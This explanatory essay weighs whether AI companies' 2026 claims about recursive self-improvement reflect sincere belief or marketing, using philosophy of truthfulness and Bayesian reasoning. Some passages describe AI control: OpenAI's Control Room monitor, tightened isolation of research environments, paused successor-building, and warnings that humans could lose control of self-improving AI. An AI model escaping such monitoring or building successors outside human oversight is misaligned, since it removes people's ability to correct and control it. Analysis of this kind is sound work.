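# Can sincere belief and hype about AI self-improvement be told apart?

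## What AI companies have claimed about self-improving AI

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human involvement. Since 2023, and far more often in 2026, leading AI companies have said that some form of it is close or has already begun. Most of these statements come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude; executives at Google and Meta made similar ones late in 2026. The companies hold most of the evidence because they do the work on their own computers, often with unreleased models. They also use their predictions to raise money. Some observers therefore regard these statements as a sales pitch, while others regard them as testimony from the people best placed to know.

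*RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea of self-improving AI to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, which he called an "intelligence explosion". OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither company invented the forecast it now makes about its own products.

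### Three claims under one name

Talk of recursive self-improvement (RSI) mixes three claims, and there can be strong evidence for one and almost none for another.

The most modest claim is that AI writes much of a company's code. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written or co-written 80% of the company's code as of May, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code, its programming tool. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a similar figure for his company in April. These percentages measure the amount of code and don't show who decided what it should do, who checked it, or whether anyone would have bothered to write it by hand.

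A stronger claim is that AI speeds up research that people direct (AI-assisted research). This does not follow from the share of code AI writes, because a company could truthfully report that AI writes nearly all its code and still be moving only somewhat faster than before. For example, if programming takes up 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Even if programming took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times, because the rest of the time goes on deciding what to try, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean.

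How far AI helps also depends heavily on the task. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI also reported that agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

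The strongest claim is that AI builds its successor alone. The AI would choose the design, prepare the data, run the training, diagnose problems and judge the result, and the new system would then repeat the process. None of the four companies has said that it has such a system. Even with one, progress could level off instead of accelerating if each improvement were harder to make than the last, or if development had to wait for scarce chips. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, cited limits of this kind, "data and compute bottlenecks", in response to Anthropic's June figures.

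People use the label "RSI" for both of the stronger claims, which causes much of the confusion. OpenAI defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". AI-assisted research already meets that definition. But in the same document, the company asks readers not to take its reporting as a sign that it intends to pursue "full RSI", so it also has a stricter sense in mind. When OpenAI wrote earlier in 2026 that it saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, readers could have understood this to mean either that AI tools were helping its researchers or that machines were starting to take over the researchers' job, depending on which definition they used.

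### From "larval" to "High"

An early example of a company's rhetoric going further than its specific claims is "The Gentle Singularity", a blog post that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in June 2025. It opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." "Takeoff" is the field's word for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. But as Kahn (2025) noted in *Past the event horizon?*, Altman was describing researchers who use AI to develop better AI. His evidence was that scientists had told OpenAI they were two or three times more productive than before, which is a claim about individual people based on their own impressions. He conceded that this was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code unaided, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

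Software that rewrites its own code already existed on a small scale. Kahn described the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the AI researcher Jeff Clune and a team from the Tokyo startup Sakana AI had published a few weeks earlier. It was a coding agent that read the logs of its own test runs, proposed and made a single change to its code, and took the test again. The system kept working versions in an archive, including those that scored worse than the versions they came from, so that later rounds could build on any of them. Over 80 generations, its score on SWE-bench, a common programming test, rose from 20% to 50%. But the agent changed the program that uses a language model and did not train a better model, which is what the companies mean by a successor.

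In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can sincerely adopt a goal that it thinks it will probably miss. By June 2026 the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah was reporting that OpenAI predicted RSI by March 2028, and it explained RSI as a stage at which AI could design and train the next generation with little human involvement. This report presented the goal as a forecast, and it replaced an automated researcher, which might still work on problems that people set, with something close to full RSI.

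Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the boldest numerical forecast. In May 2026, the technology news site The Decoder reported that he put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. This is a forecast of full RSI with specific dates and probabilities, so Clark can publicly turn out to be wrong.

Anthropic's essay, published in June, was more guarded. The company wrote that AI systems "could" become able to design, build and train their successors in the near future. Of the three scenarios it described, it thought the most likely was that AI would keep accelerating the engineering while people stayed in control of research. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with Clark's 60%, unless the essay covered a shorter period. Axios dropped some of this caution in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help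 build its own successors*, which opened with the claim that AI soon "will be able to advance itself without human involvement".

In September the companies began to describe self-improvement as something already happening. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and said that other models had played a significant role in supervising its training, a first for the company, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) A few days later OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the research-intern goal, with people still setting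 the priorities. According to figures published by Anthropic and cited in Basu's *AI's great divergence* (2026), Claude had led fewer than 1% of the company's AI research tasks in February and more than a quarter by August, under human supervision.

OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting AI-assisted research in which the AI's part was growing fast. On 19 September, ABC News headlined a wire story *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), and added in the headline that leading labs thought the scenario was near. The question is about full RSI, and the measurements the labs had just published do not answer it.

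Anthropic described its plans for self-improving AI to investors that autumn, as it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that "closing the loop", which he took to mean recursive self-improvement, was the core of the business plan. According to UA.News in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company told investors in an amended filing that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, though it had not found that any current model had crossed it.

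On 17 November 2026, OpenAI declared that one of its models had crossed a threshold for AI self-improvement. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, rates Astra "High" in that category under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for rating its models' dangerous abilities. Sol fell short of High, as did all three models in the earlier GPT-5.6 family, according to OpenAI's statements when it released them. Astra is the first model with this rating that OpenAI has released to the public, though an unreleased model could have reached the level sooner.

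"High" sounds like a statement about RSI, and it is really one about AI-assisted research. OpenAI's gloss, in Basu's paraphrase, is that the model is worth as much as giving every researcher another highly capable engineer. The April 2025 version of the framework kept the next level up, "Critical", for fully automated AI research. The tests behind the rating fit this reading. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists five:

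- finding out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs;
- writing a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version does;
- cutting the time it takes to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy;
- improving an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power;
- building machine-learning models for competition problems.

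Each of these tests gives the model a problem and a way of scoring the answer. Good engineers do this kind of work all day, but an AI that built its successor alone would also have to decide constantly which problems justify a month of the company's computing time, and none of the tests measures that. Mowshowitz doubted that the tests could give a full picture, but thought they were good enough when OpenAI combined them with what its staff had seen in everyday use.

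Because of the rating, OpenAI took precautions before it let more of its staff use Astra for programming. It assessed the model's behaviour, tightened the isolation of its research environments and built a central system called Control Room that monitors what models are doing and can stop them, the Argentine news site Infobae reported in *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI's sales pitch, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has section headings on professional documents, web design, cleaner code, cybersecurity, safety and price, but none on self-improvement.

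Google and Meta followed within two weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind in August 2026, credited recent gains in Gemini models partly to progress in recursive self-improvement. He gave no figure for the effect. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk pointed out in *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) that nothing in the interview implied Gemini could develop its next version unaided. At about the same time, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, predicted in a post that AI could come to automate research and improve itself, but he did not claim that it already had. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea, in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), reported his post together with Anthropic's new decision to wait two weeks before using any new advanced model to build that model's successors. Amodei had earlier proposed a wait of 60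 to 90 days.

### What the outsider has to work with

Nobody outside these companies can rerun their internal tests or try their unreleased models. Outsiders mostly have only the claims of people who work there, some of which include dates and percentages. Time published Booth's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) with the line "Should we believe them?" under the title.

*RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who found in Anthropic's June essay "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". If he is right, the same document can be both an advertisement and an honest account of what its writers expect. Evidence of marketing would then not show that a company disbelieves its own forecast, and even a sincere forecast could be wrong. This leaves open what, if anything, outsiders should infer about the future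 of AI from insiders' claims.

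## Why a sincere claim can still be inflated

Arguments about AI companies often confuse whether speakers believe a claim with whether it is true. Critics conclude from an exaggerated figure that the company lied, and defenders conclude from employees' obvious belief in a forecast that it must be sound. Either conclusion could be right, but this evidence alone doesn't establish it.

### Sincerity and accuracy

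In *Truth and Truthfulness*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) separated two qualities of a truthful person. Sincerity means that what you say reveals what you believe, and accuracy means that you do your best to acquire true beliefs. Williams called both virtues because they take effort. A sincere person resists the urge to conceal, and an accurate person resists wishful thinking, self-deception and laziness about checking.

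Colin McGinn, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, illustrated the difference with a cigarette executive. The executive may know that cigarettes are harmful and either keep quiet or lie about it. Or he may have wishfully ignored the best evidence and sincerely believe they are harmless. A smoker who asked about the risk could hear the same reassurance in either case, and the executive's sincerity would not make the smoker any safer.

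A sincere and careful claim can still be false. A review of Williams's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of someone who sincerely shouts that a bear is coming, with as much care as anyone could expect, when it is really an enemy in a convincing bear suit. McGinn pointed out that a careless belief can also turn out to be true, as when someone decides through wishful thinking that he will win the lottery and then wins it. He concluded that our duty is to respect the evidence, since it is our only route to the truth. Accuracy in this sense means believing what the evidence supports, so an accurate person can still be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

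Some speakers have no settled belief behind what they say. In *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt (2005) argued that a liar must think he knows the truth, because he is trying to lead other people away from it. A bullshitter, in Frankfurt's sense, does not care whether what he says is true. He picks his statements to suit his purpose and hides the fact that he isn't trying to describe the world accurately. His statements may still happen to be true. Frankfurt compared them to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing but is still a fake because of how it was made.

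Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk without knowing what they are talking about. An executive is in roughly that position when investors ask how soon AI will build its own successor, and so is a professor when a journalist asks them to dismiss a model they have never used.

Imagine four chief executives who each announce that AI has made their company's research four times as fast. Williams's two questions, with Frankfurt's addition, sort them like this:

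| | Belief follows the evidence | Belief does not follow the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Says what they believe | Honest knowledge: careful measurements came out at four | Honest error: the work feels four times as fast, and nobody has checked |
| Does not say what they believe | Lying: the measurements came out at 1.5, and the executive knows it | Bullshit: the executive never asked for a figure, and four sounds good |

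The bullshitter fits the grid only loosely, because he may hold no belief about the figure at all. A liar who is wrong about the facts can tell the truth by accident. The larger difficulty is that an outsider hears the same sentence from all four. Petter Naessan (2005), reviewing Frankfurt's book, asked whether we need to know that a speaker is indifferent to the truth before we can identify bullshit. If we do, few people outside a company could prove the charge.

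People can also mislead without saying anything false. In one of Williams's examples, a woman says "Someone has been opening your mail" when she opened it herself. The sentence is true, but the listener assumes she means someone else. Statistics can mislead in the same way. According to a post by the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk, which wunan quoted on the online forum LessWrong, Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.5 included both the median uplift reported by heavy users, 2 times, and the mean, more than 3. If Anthropic had published only the mean, the statement would have been true, but many readers would have thought that the typical user had tripled their output. Wijk suspected that the users' reports were too high, but that is a separate problem from how Anthropic presented them.

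### From the true speed-up to the reported one

A number can therefore grow at several points between the facts and the press release. Written as a multiplication:

reported speed-up = true speed-up × error in the evidence × belief bias × reporting bias

Error in the evidence is the speed-up that the speaker's information indicates, divided by the real speed-up. Belief bias is the speed-up the speaker believes in, divided by the one the information indicates, and it differs from 1 when wishes or interests shape the speaker's reasoning. Reporting bias is the speed-up the speaker claims, divided by the one the speaker believes in. The equation is true by definition, because each factor divides one stage by the stage before it. It therefore can't be used to estimate the size of any factor, but it does show where to look for each kind of mistake. The shout about the bear contains only error in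 the evidence. The executive who ignores the research on smoking has a belief bias, and the one who lies about it has a reporting bias.

Take an invented company where AI has truly made research 1.5 times as fast, so that a three-month project takes two months. The staff's experience with AI has been unusually good, partly because the company tends to hire people who were already impressed by it, and the evidence in front of them indicates 1.8 (an error of 1.2). They would like the technology to work, and they come to believe in a speed-up of about 2.3 (a belief bias of 1.3). The company then announces a figure 1.7 times higher than that:

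1.5 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.7 ≈ 4

A company whose research really was four times as fast, and which measured the speed-up properly, believed the result and reported it accurately, would announce the same fourfold speed-up as a company whose figure was inflated. Readers can't tell the two companies apart from the announcement alone.

If everyone at the first company were sincere, the reporting bias would be 1 and the company would announce a speed-up of 2.3, which is still 56% above the truth. A sincere company with the same error in its evidence but a belief bias of 2.2 would announce about 4, since 1.5 × 1.2 × 2.2 is about 4. An outsider who learned that the true speed-up was 1.5 would know that the claim of 4 was inflated, but not whether anyone had lied.

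The reporting bias of 1.7 can come from several small exaggerations rather than one big lie, because many people handle a company's statement. If a manager, an executive and a press officer each round the figure up by a fifth, the result is 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.7, and each may feel they have only tidied it. Williams noted that a team can have or lack the virtues of truth as a group.

For forecasts, the factors can multiply the odds instead of the probability, which cannot exceed 100%. Clark's 60% for a fully automated successor by the end of 2028 equals odds of 1.5 to 1. If the three distortions in the invented example had inflated those odds, the forecast without them would have been about 36%.

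Any of the factors can also be smaller than 1. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this in a study of software developers who had to do some tasks without AI. The developers chose which tasks to submit, and one told METR how painful it would be if a task turned out to be "AI-disallowed". Developers who feel that way will probably hold back the tasks on which AI helps them most, which would make the measured speed-up too low. Sceptics can also understate the truth at every stage. A critic who says that AI gives no speed-up (a figure of 1) when the real figure is 1.5 has understated it by a third, perhaps because of unrepresentative evidence, a wish to be right or a preference for strong claims.

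It also matters what a reported speed-up measures. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools, but put the change in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher. Both answers may be honest, but a speaker who gives the speed figure to an audience that cares about value inflates the claim, even if nobody has made a mistake. The same happens when someone presents a figure for programming as a figure for a whole company.

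### How others have tried to separate the factors

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large building projects cost more than their planners promised, has faced a similar problem in separating honest from dishonest forecasts. In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), he compared three explanations for the overruns: technical mistakes, psychological bias and deliberate misrepresentation to win approval for a project. He rejected technical mistakes because honest errors should scatter around zero, with some projects costing more than planned and some less, whereas the errors in his data leaned towards overruns. Likewise, random error in the evidence would make some AI companies' claims too high and others' too low. Most would be too high only if something selected for upward errors or if bias entered later.

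Separating psychological bias from deliberate misrepresentation is harder. In his *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), Flyvbjerg describes optimism bias as self-deception and strategic misrepresentation as deliberate deception, and notes that both lead to the same overspending. He distinguishes them by the pressure on the planners. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), he proposes that bias in small projects, which top managers ignore, comes mainly from honest misjudgement. In big, strategically important projects, he expects misrepresentation to dominate, though honest misjudgement would probably also be present.

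Few projects have more strategic importance than an AI that builds its successor, so under Flyvbjerg's rule, reporting bias would be the most likely cause of any error in claims about it. That is only a reasonable starting guess, because it is not yet certain that there is a large error to explain. Once a tram line opens, anyone can compare its final cost with the forecast, but there is no agreed final figure for how much AI has sped up research at OpenAI or Anthropic.

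The main explanations of what AI companies say differ in which part of the multiplication they make large:

- If insiders have seen privileged evidence, such as unreleased models and internal research data, the true speed-up is large and the other factors are close to 1.
- If the claims are marketing, reporting bias is large. The speakers believe much less than they say, or have not troubled to form a belief.
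- If equity, funding or a sense of mission bends what people sincerely believe, belief bias is large.
- If companies fill up with people who already expected fast progress, error in the evidence is large, because the people with the most favourable impressions are the ones inside.
- If speakers stress or time an honest forecast for its effect on an audience (strategic amplification), reporting bias is large again, but there is a serious belief underneath.

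Marketing and strategic amplification can therefore produce the same gap between public and private statements, and they differ only in what the speaker privately believes. Several explanations can also be true at once, as in the invented company.

### What a bold claim is worth as evidence

When an outsider hears a company predict rapid self-improvement, how far they should revise their opinion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states that the odds before the observation, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, give the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

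Here is an example with made-up numbers. Say you think a company's fourfold speed-up is equally likely to be real or marketing. A company with a real fourfold speed-up would announce it 90% of the time, because the news would help attract staff and investors. A company that only wanted the staff and investors would make the same announcement 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so the announcement raises the probability that the speed-up is real from 50% to 53%.

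Repeating a claim adds little evidence. Ten independent observations with that ratio would raise the probability to about 76%, but ten announcements by one company are not independent. Whether good data or a skilled publicity department led to the first announcement, the same cause will usually lead to the other nine. For the same reason, a well-known sceptic's tenth dismissal adds little to the first.

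Now suppose the company repeats its figure in a document where a knowingly false statement could lead to prosecution. A company with a real speed-up might do this 60% of the time and one engaged in marketing only 10% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds that the speed-up is real rise from about 1.1 to 1 to nearly 7 to 1, a probability of 87%.

But that calculation left out a company whose staff sincerely but wrongly believe in a fourfold speed-up. They have no reason to fear a penalty for lying, so they too might sign 60% of the time. If so, a signature is equally likely whether sincere staff are right or mistaken, and the likelihood ratio between those two cases is exactly 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The signed document is evidence against marketing but not against honest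 error, so it strongly supports sincerity and only indirectly supports a fourfold speed-up.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

A comparison between claims is useful when only one factor changes. If the same executive speaks to a podcast host in the morning and signs a legal filing in the afternoon, the true speed-up, the evidence and the executive's beliefs are the same all day, so a difference between the two claims most likely comes from reporting. Penalties have limited reach because they mainly affect reporting. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, lists strict audits of forecasts and criminal penalties for purposely misleading ones among the remedies for strategic deception. The threat of prosecution does little to correct people who have deceived themselves, since they do not know they have anything to hide.

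Comparing how fast people feel they work with how fast they actually work tests the beliefs themselves. In METR's May survey, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects that they had in mind its earlier findings of a gap between perceived and actual productivity. If so, some of the difference comes from how people judge their own work, though AI may also help less with the work METR's staff do. Only timing the work could settle that. The broad consistency of the survey answers doesn't show that they are accurate, because a person who overestimates every gain by the same amount will also answer consistently.

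Outsiders who examine a company's reasoning can find faults that have nothing to do with honesty. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the results were little help in judging the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic had framed them and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The survey would have been just as weak if everyone at Anthropic had been entirely sincere. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out a way in which AI research could speed up substantially, so outside scrutiny does not always push estimates down.

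| Observation | What it compares | Factor it could isolate | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of audience | One speaker's claims where a false statement is cheap and where it is expensive | Reporting bias | Error in the evidence and belief bias, which go with the speaker to every audience |
| Costly action | What insiders say and what they give up because of it | Reporting bias | Error in the evidence and belief bias, since a mistaken believer pays the same price |
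| Measured against felt speed-up | Timed work and the workers' own estimates | Belief bias, mixed with any error in the evidence the workers relied on | Reporting bias, and whether the timed tasks are typical |
| Scored forecasts | Dated predictions and what happened | The combined size of all three distortions | How much of the total comes from each distortion |
| Outsiders given access | Internal data and the conclusions the company drew from them | Error in the evidence | What insiders privately believe, and so the split between belief bias and reporting bias |

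## The view that the claims are marketing

Many critics think that AI companies talk about self-improving AI because it brings them money, favourable laws or attention. If they are right, any exaggeration is mostly reporting bias. Critics have mostly made this case in interviews, columns and social-media posts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observed the same of scepticism about AI catastrophe in general, and found hardly any scholarly work that develops that scepticism systematically. Perhaps for that reason, critics use "marketing" to mean at least four different accusations.

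### Four versions of the charge

The simplest version of this view is that talk of self-improvement raises capital. An investor who expects Anthropic to own the system that builds every later system will pay far more for its shares than one who expects it to sell a good programming assistant. AI companies need such investors because computing is expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing power in the first half of 2026 and about $5 billion more in the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, described the motive in Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*: businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off".

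Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, supplied the phrase people now attach to this version. In June 2026, Daily Sabah quoted him as saying that the companies' talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) He was talking about the slowdown proposals, not the forecasts of self-improvement. He criticized the forecasts in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, where he said Anthropic had pulled "a bait and switch" by raising the fear of losing control of AI when it had shown only faster coding under human control. That criticism could be fair even if Anthropic's staff believed every word they wrote. Marcus also thought people should consider the argument for slowing down.

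In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he didn't think Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine. Based on Amodei's blog posts, he thought Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead".

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a different accusation in October 2025. He said Anthropic's Jack Clark was concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A large company can afford safety rules that would ruin a small one, so it could get rid of competitors by frightening the government into imposing them. Daily Sabah reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun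 has made a similar argument. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a partisan column, points to Anthropic's lobbying for limits on chip exports and its doubts about open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with Claude.

In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested that the company with the best model could show it wasn't seeking an advantage if it stopped using that model for advanced AI research but let everyone else have access to it. He complained that Anthropic had done the opposite. Howard does not want self-improvement to slow down, but he thinks a company that does should be willing to take this step.

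Sacks's theory does not fit every company's record on regulation well. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted in The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Meta had all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, which he called the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. Companies that used fear to obtain strict rules would probably have welcomed the bill. Lovely's list does not include Anthropic, the company Sacks was accusing, so this evidence does not clear it.

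A third group of critics thinks that talk about the future distracts people from the present. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, told reporters that the real danger was already here, in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the term "artificial intelligence" obscures ordinary automation while a few companies gain power. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists questions that companies can avoid by talking about extinction, such as copyright and surveillance. It adds that companies can appear to call for regulation while "lesser" technologies escape it. Critics made the same complaint in 2023 after more than 350 researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*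 lists the harms they thought more pressing, such as exploited labour and stolen data.

Whittaker and Sacks both distrust the companies' warnings. Sacks fears that the warnings will lead to too much regulation, while Whittaker's side fears that they will prevent the regulation that matters. Both could be right about different laws. However, the distraction argument is mainly about the warnings' effect, and a warning can distract people even if nobody intended it to.

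The last version of this view is that companies are copying each other. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". The term did spread quickly. *RSI Is the New AGI* says it "erupted on social media" after Anthropic's June essay. But OpenAI had set its goal of an automated researcher the previous October, so at most it borrowed the term from Anthropic. Riedl's explanation fits Google better, because Kavukcuoglu's remarks about Gemini came in late November, when the term was already fashionable.

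### How a warning can advertise a product

In 2021, Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" and offered an explanation of how fear can help sell something. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines criti-hype as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around the technology it criticises. "This AI will cure cancer" and "this AI could escape our control" both assume that the AI is extraordinarily powerful, so a customer or investor hears that about the product whether the predicted result is good or bad. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast page featuring Vinsel, says that talk of ruin is what people tell you "when they're selling something".

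Criti-hype is primarily a fault of critics. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* gives the example of emotion AI, software that supposedly detects what people feel. If campaigners demand a ban in one setting because the software reads emotions so well, they support its makers' claim that it works. The makers can then use that claim to sell it where it isn't banned. AI companies that warn about their own products are both critic and seller. Kersting parodied their message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". About a year later, Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos to the public because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software.

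But the emotion AI example works because the software doesn't do what its makers claim. If AI does speed up AI research, someone who warns about it isn't spreading a false belief by assuming that it does. Vinsel's argument explains how a company could gain from a frightening claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

Frightening claims also help sell a product only when the danger comes from something the buyer wants. A carmaker can boast that its car is frighteningly fast, but not that the brakes might fail. Anthropic's June essay made both kinds of claim. The statement that Claude writes most of the company's code is an excellent advertisement for Claude Code, one of the main sources of the company's growth. The warning that people might lose control of AI is more like saying the brakes might fail, so it is harder to explain as an attempt to win customers. It makes more sense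 if it was meant for regulators, or if the company believes it.

The essay was also more cautious than most advertisements. Anthropic said that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, but admitted that this almost certainly overstated the real gain, a caveat that Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* acknowledged. A July 2026 commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu argued that this restraint makes the story more persuasive. That may be true, but if boldness and caution both count as signs of marketing, no tone Anthropic could have chosen would count against the theory.

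### The money and the dates

The critics' most concrete evidence is the timing. Anthropic published its essay on 4 June 2026. According to Scientific American, the company had filed confidentially for an IPO days earlier, not long after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion. OpenAI, which also announced a confidential filing in early June, published a document on 8 June that repeated its March 2028 target and raised the idea of an international body that could slow AI development. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that the two companies issued their warnings, released their most powerful models and filed to go public within the same fortnight.

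On 12 September, with Anthropic's listing apparently close, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The timing was awkward for a sales campaign, as Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that the banks handling the sale might lower the valuation or postpone the listing. On the same day, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI no longer planned to list in 2026, citing safety. The Hindustan Times article also mentions a legal motive for candour. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, said that disclosing the risks properly would limit Anthropic's liability for fraud if disaster struck.

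Anthropic went ahead with the sale on 18 November, pricing 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had projected earlier in the month, and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). About $79.4 billion was to go to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. A private sale of shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others raised another $26 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compared the public sale with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, although SpaceX's total reached $85.7 billion after its banks bought extra shares.

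Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, roughly twice its valuation before the June essay. The talk of self-improvement may have contributed to the increase, but so may revenue, which reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as in the same period of 2025. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

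### What honest timing would look like

The timing is evidence of marketing only if honest companies would be less likely to show the same pattern. Anthropic was going public from early June to mid-November, so anything it published in those five and a half months came out during an IPO. Closeness to a launch is no better evidence, because both companies release new models roughly every four to six weeks, according to Daily Sabah, so no day is more than about three weeks from a launch.

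Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company has six financial milestones a year, such as funding rounds and filings, and that critics find an essay suspicious if it appears within two weeks before or after one. If these periods don't overlap, they cover 6 × 29 = 174 days, or 48% of the year, so an honest company that published on random days would look suspicious about half the time. Even if a company engaged in marketing always published during these periods, its essays would be only 1/0.48, or about 2.1, times as likely to fall in them as the honest company's. A reader who was 50% confident that an essay was marketing would become 68% confident after learning that it appeared in one of these periods.

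A narrower test that counted only the five days after each milestone could give a stronger result. Those days would cover 8% of the year, so the ratio could be as high as 12. Anthropic's essay, published days after its filing, might pass this test. But critics noticed that coincidence before the test was chosen. They could equally have pointed to an essay published just before a filing, during a funding round or in the week of a launch, and with so many possible coincidences, it would be surprising not to find one.

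Even an honest company's publication dates wouldn't be random. Claude's improvement at programming increased Anthropic's revenue, which made an IPO possible, and also produced the internal figures that the essay reported. This shared cause could explain why the essay and the filing came at about the same time. Sincere belief could even be a reason for the fundraising, since an executive who expected AI to build its own successor within two years would want money to buy as many chips as possible before then.

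Critics also time their statements. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a letter on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026), the signatories accused Anthropic of using its image as a safe company to attract investors while it weakened its commitments and backed rules that would benefit it. They included several Nobel laureates and, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'*, Thomas Wolf of the AI platform Hugging Face. They obviously picked the date to get attention, but that is no reason to think they didn't mean what they signed.

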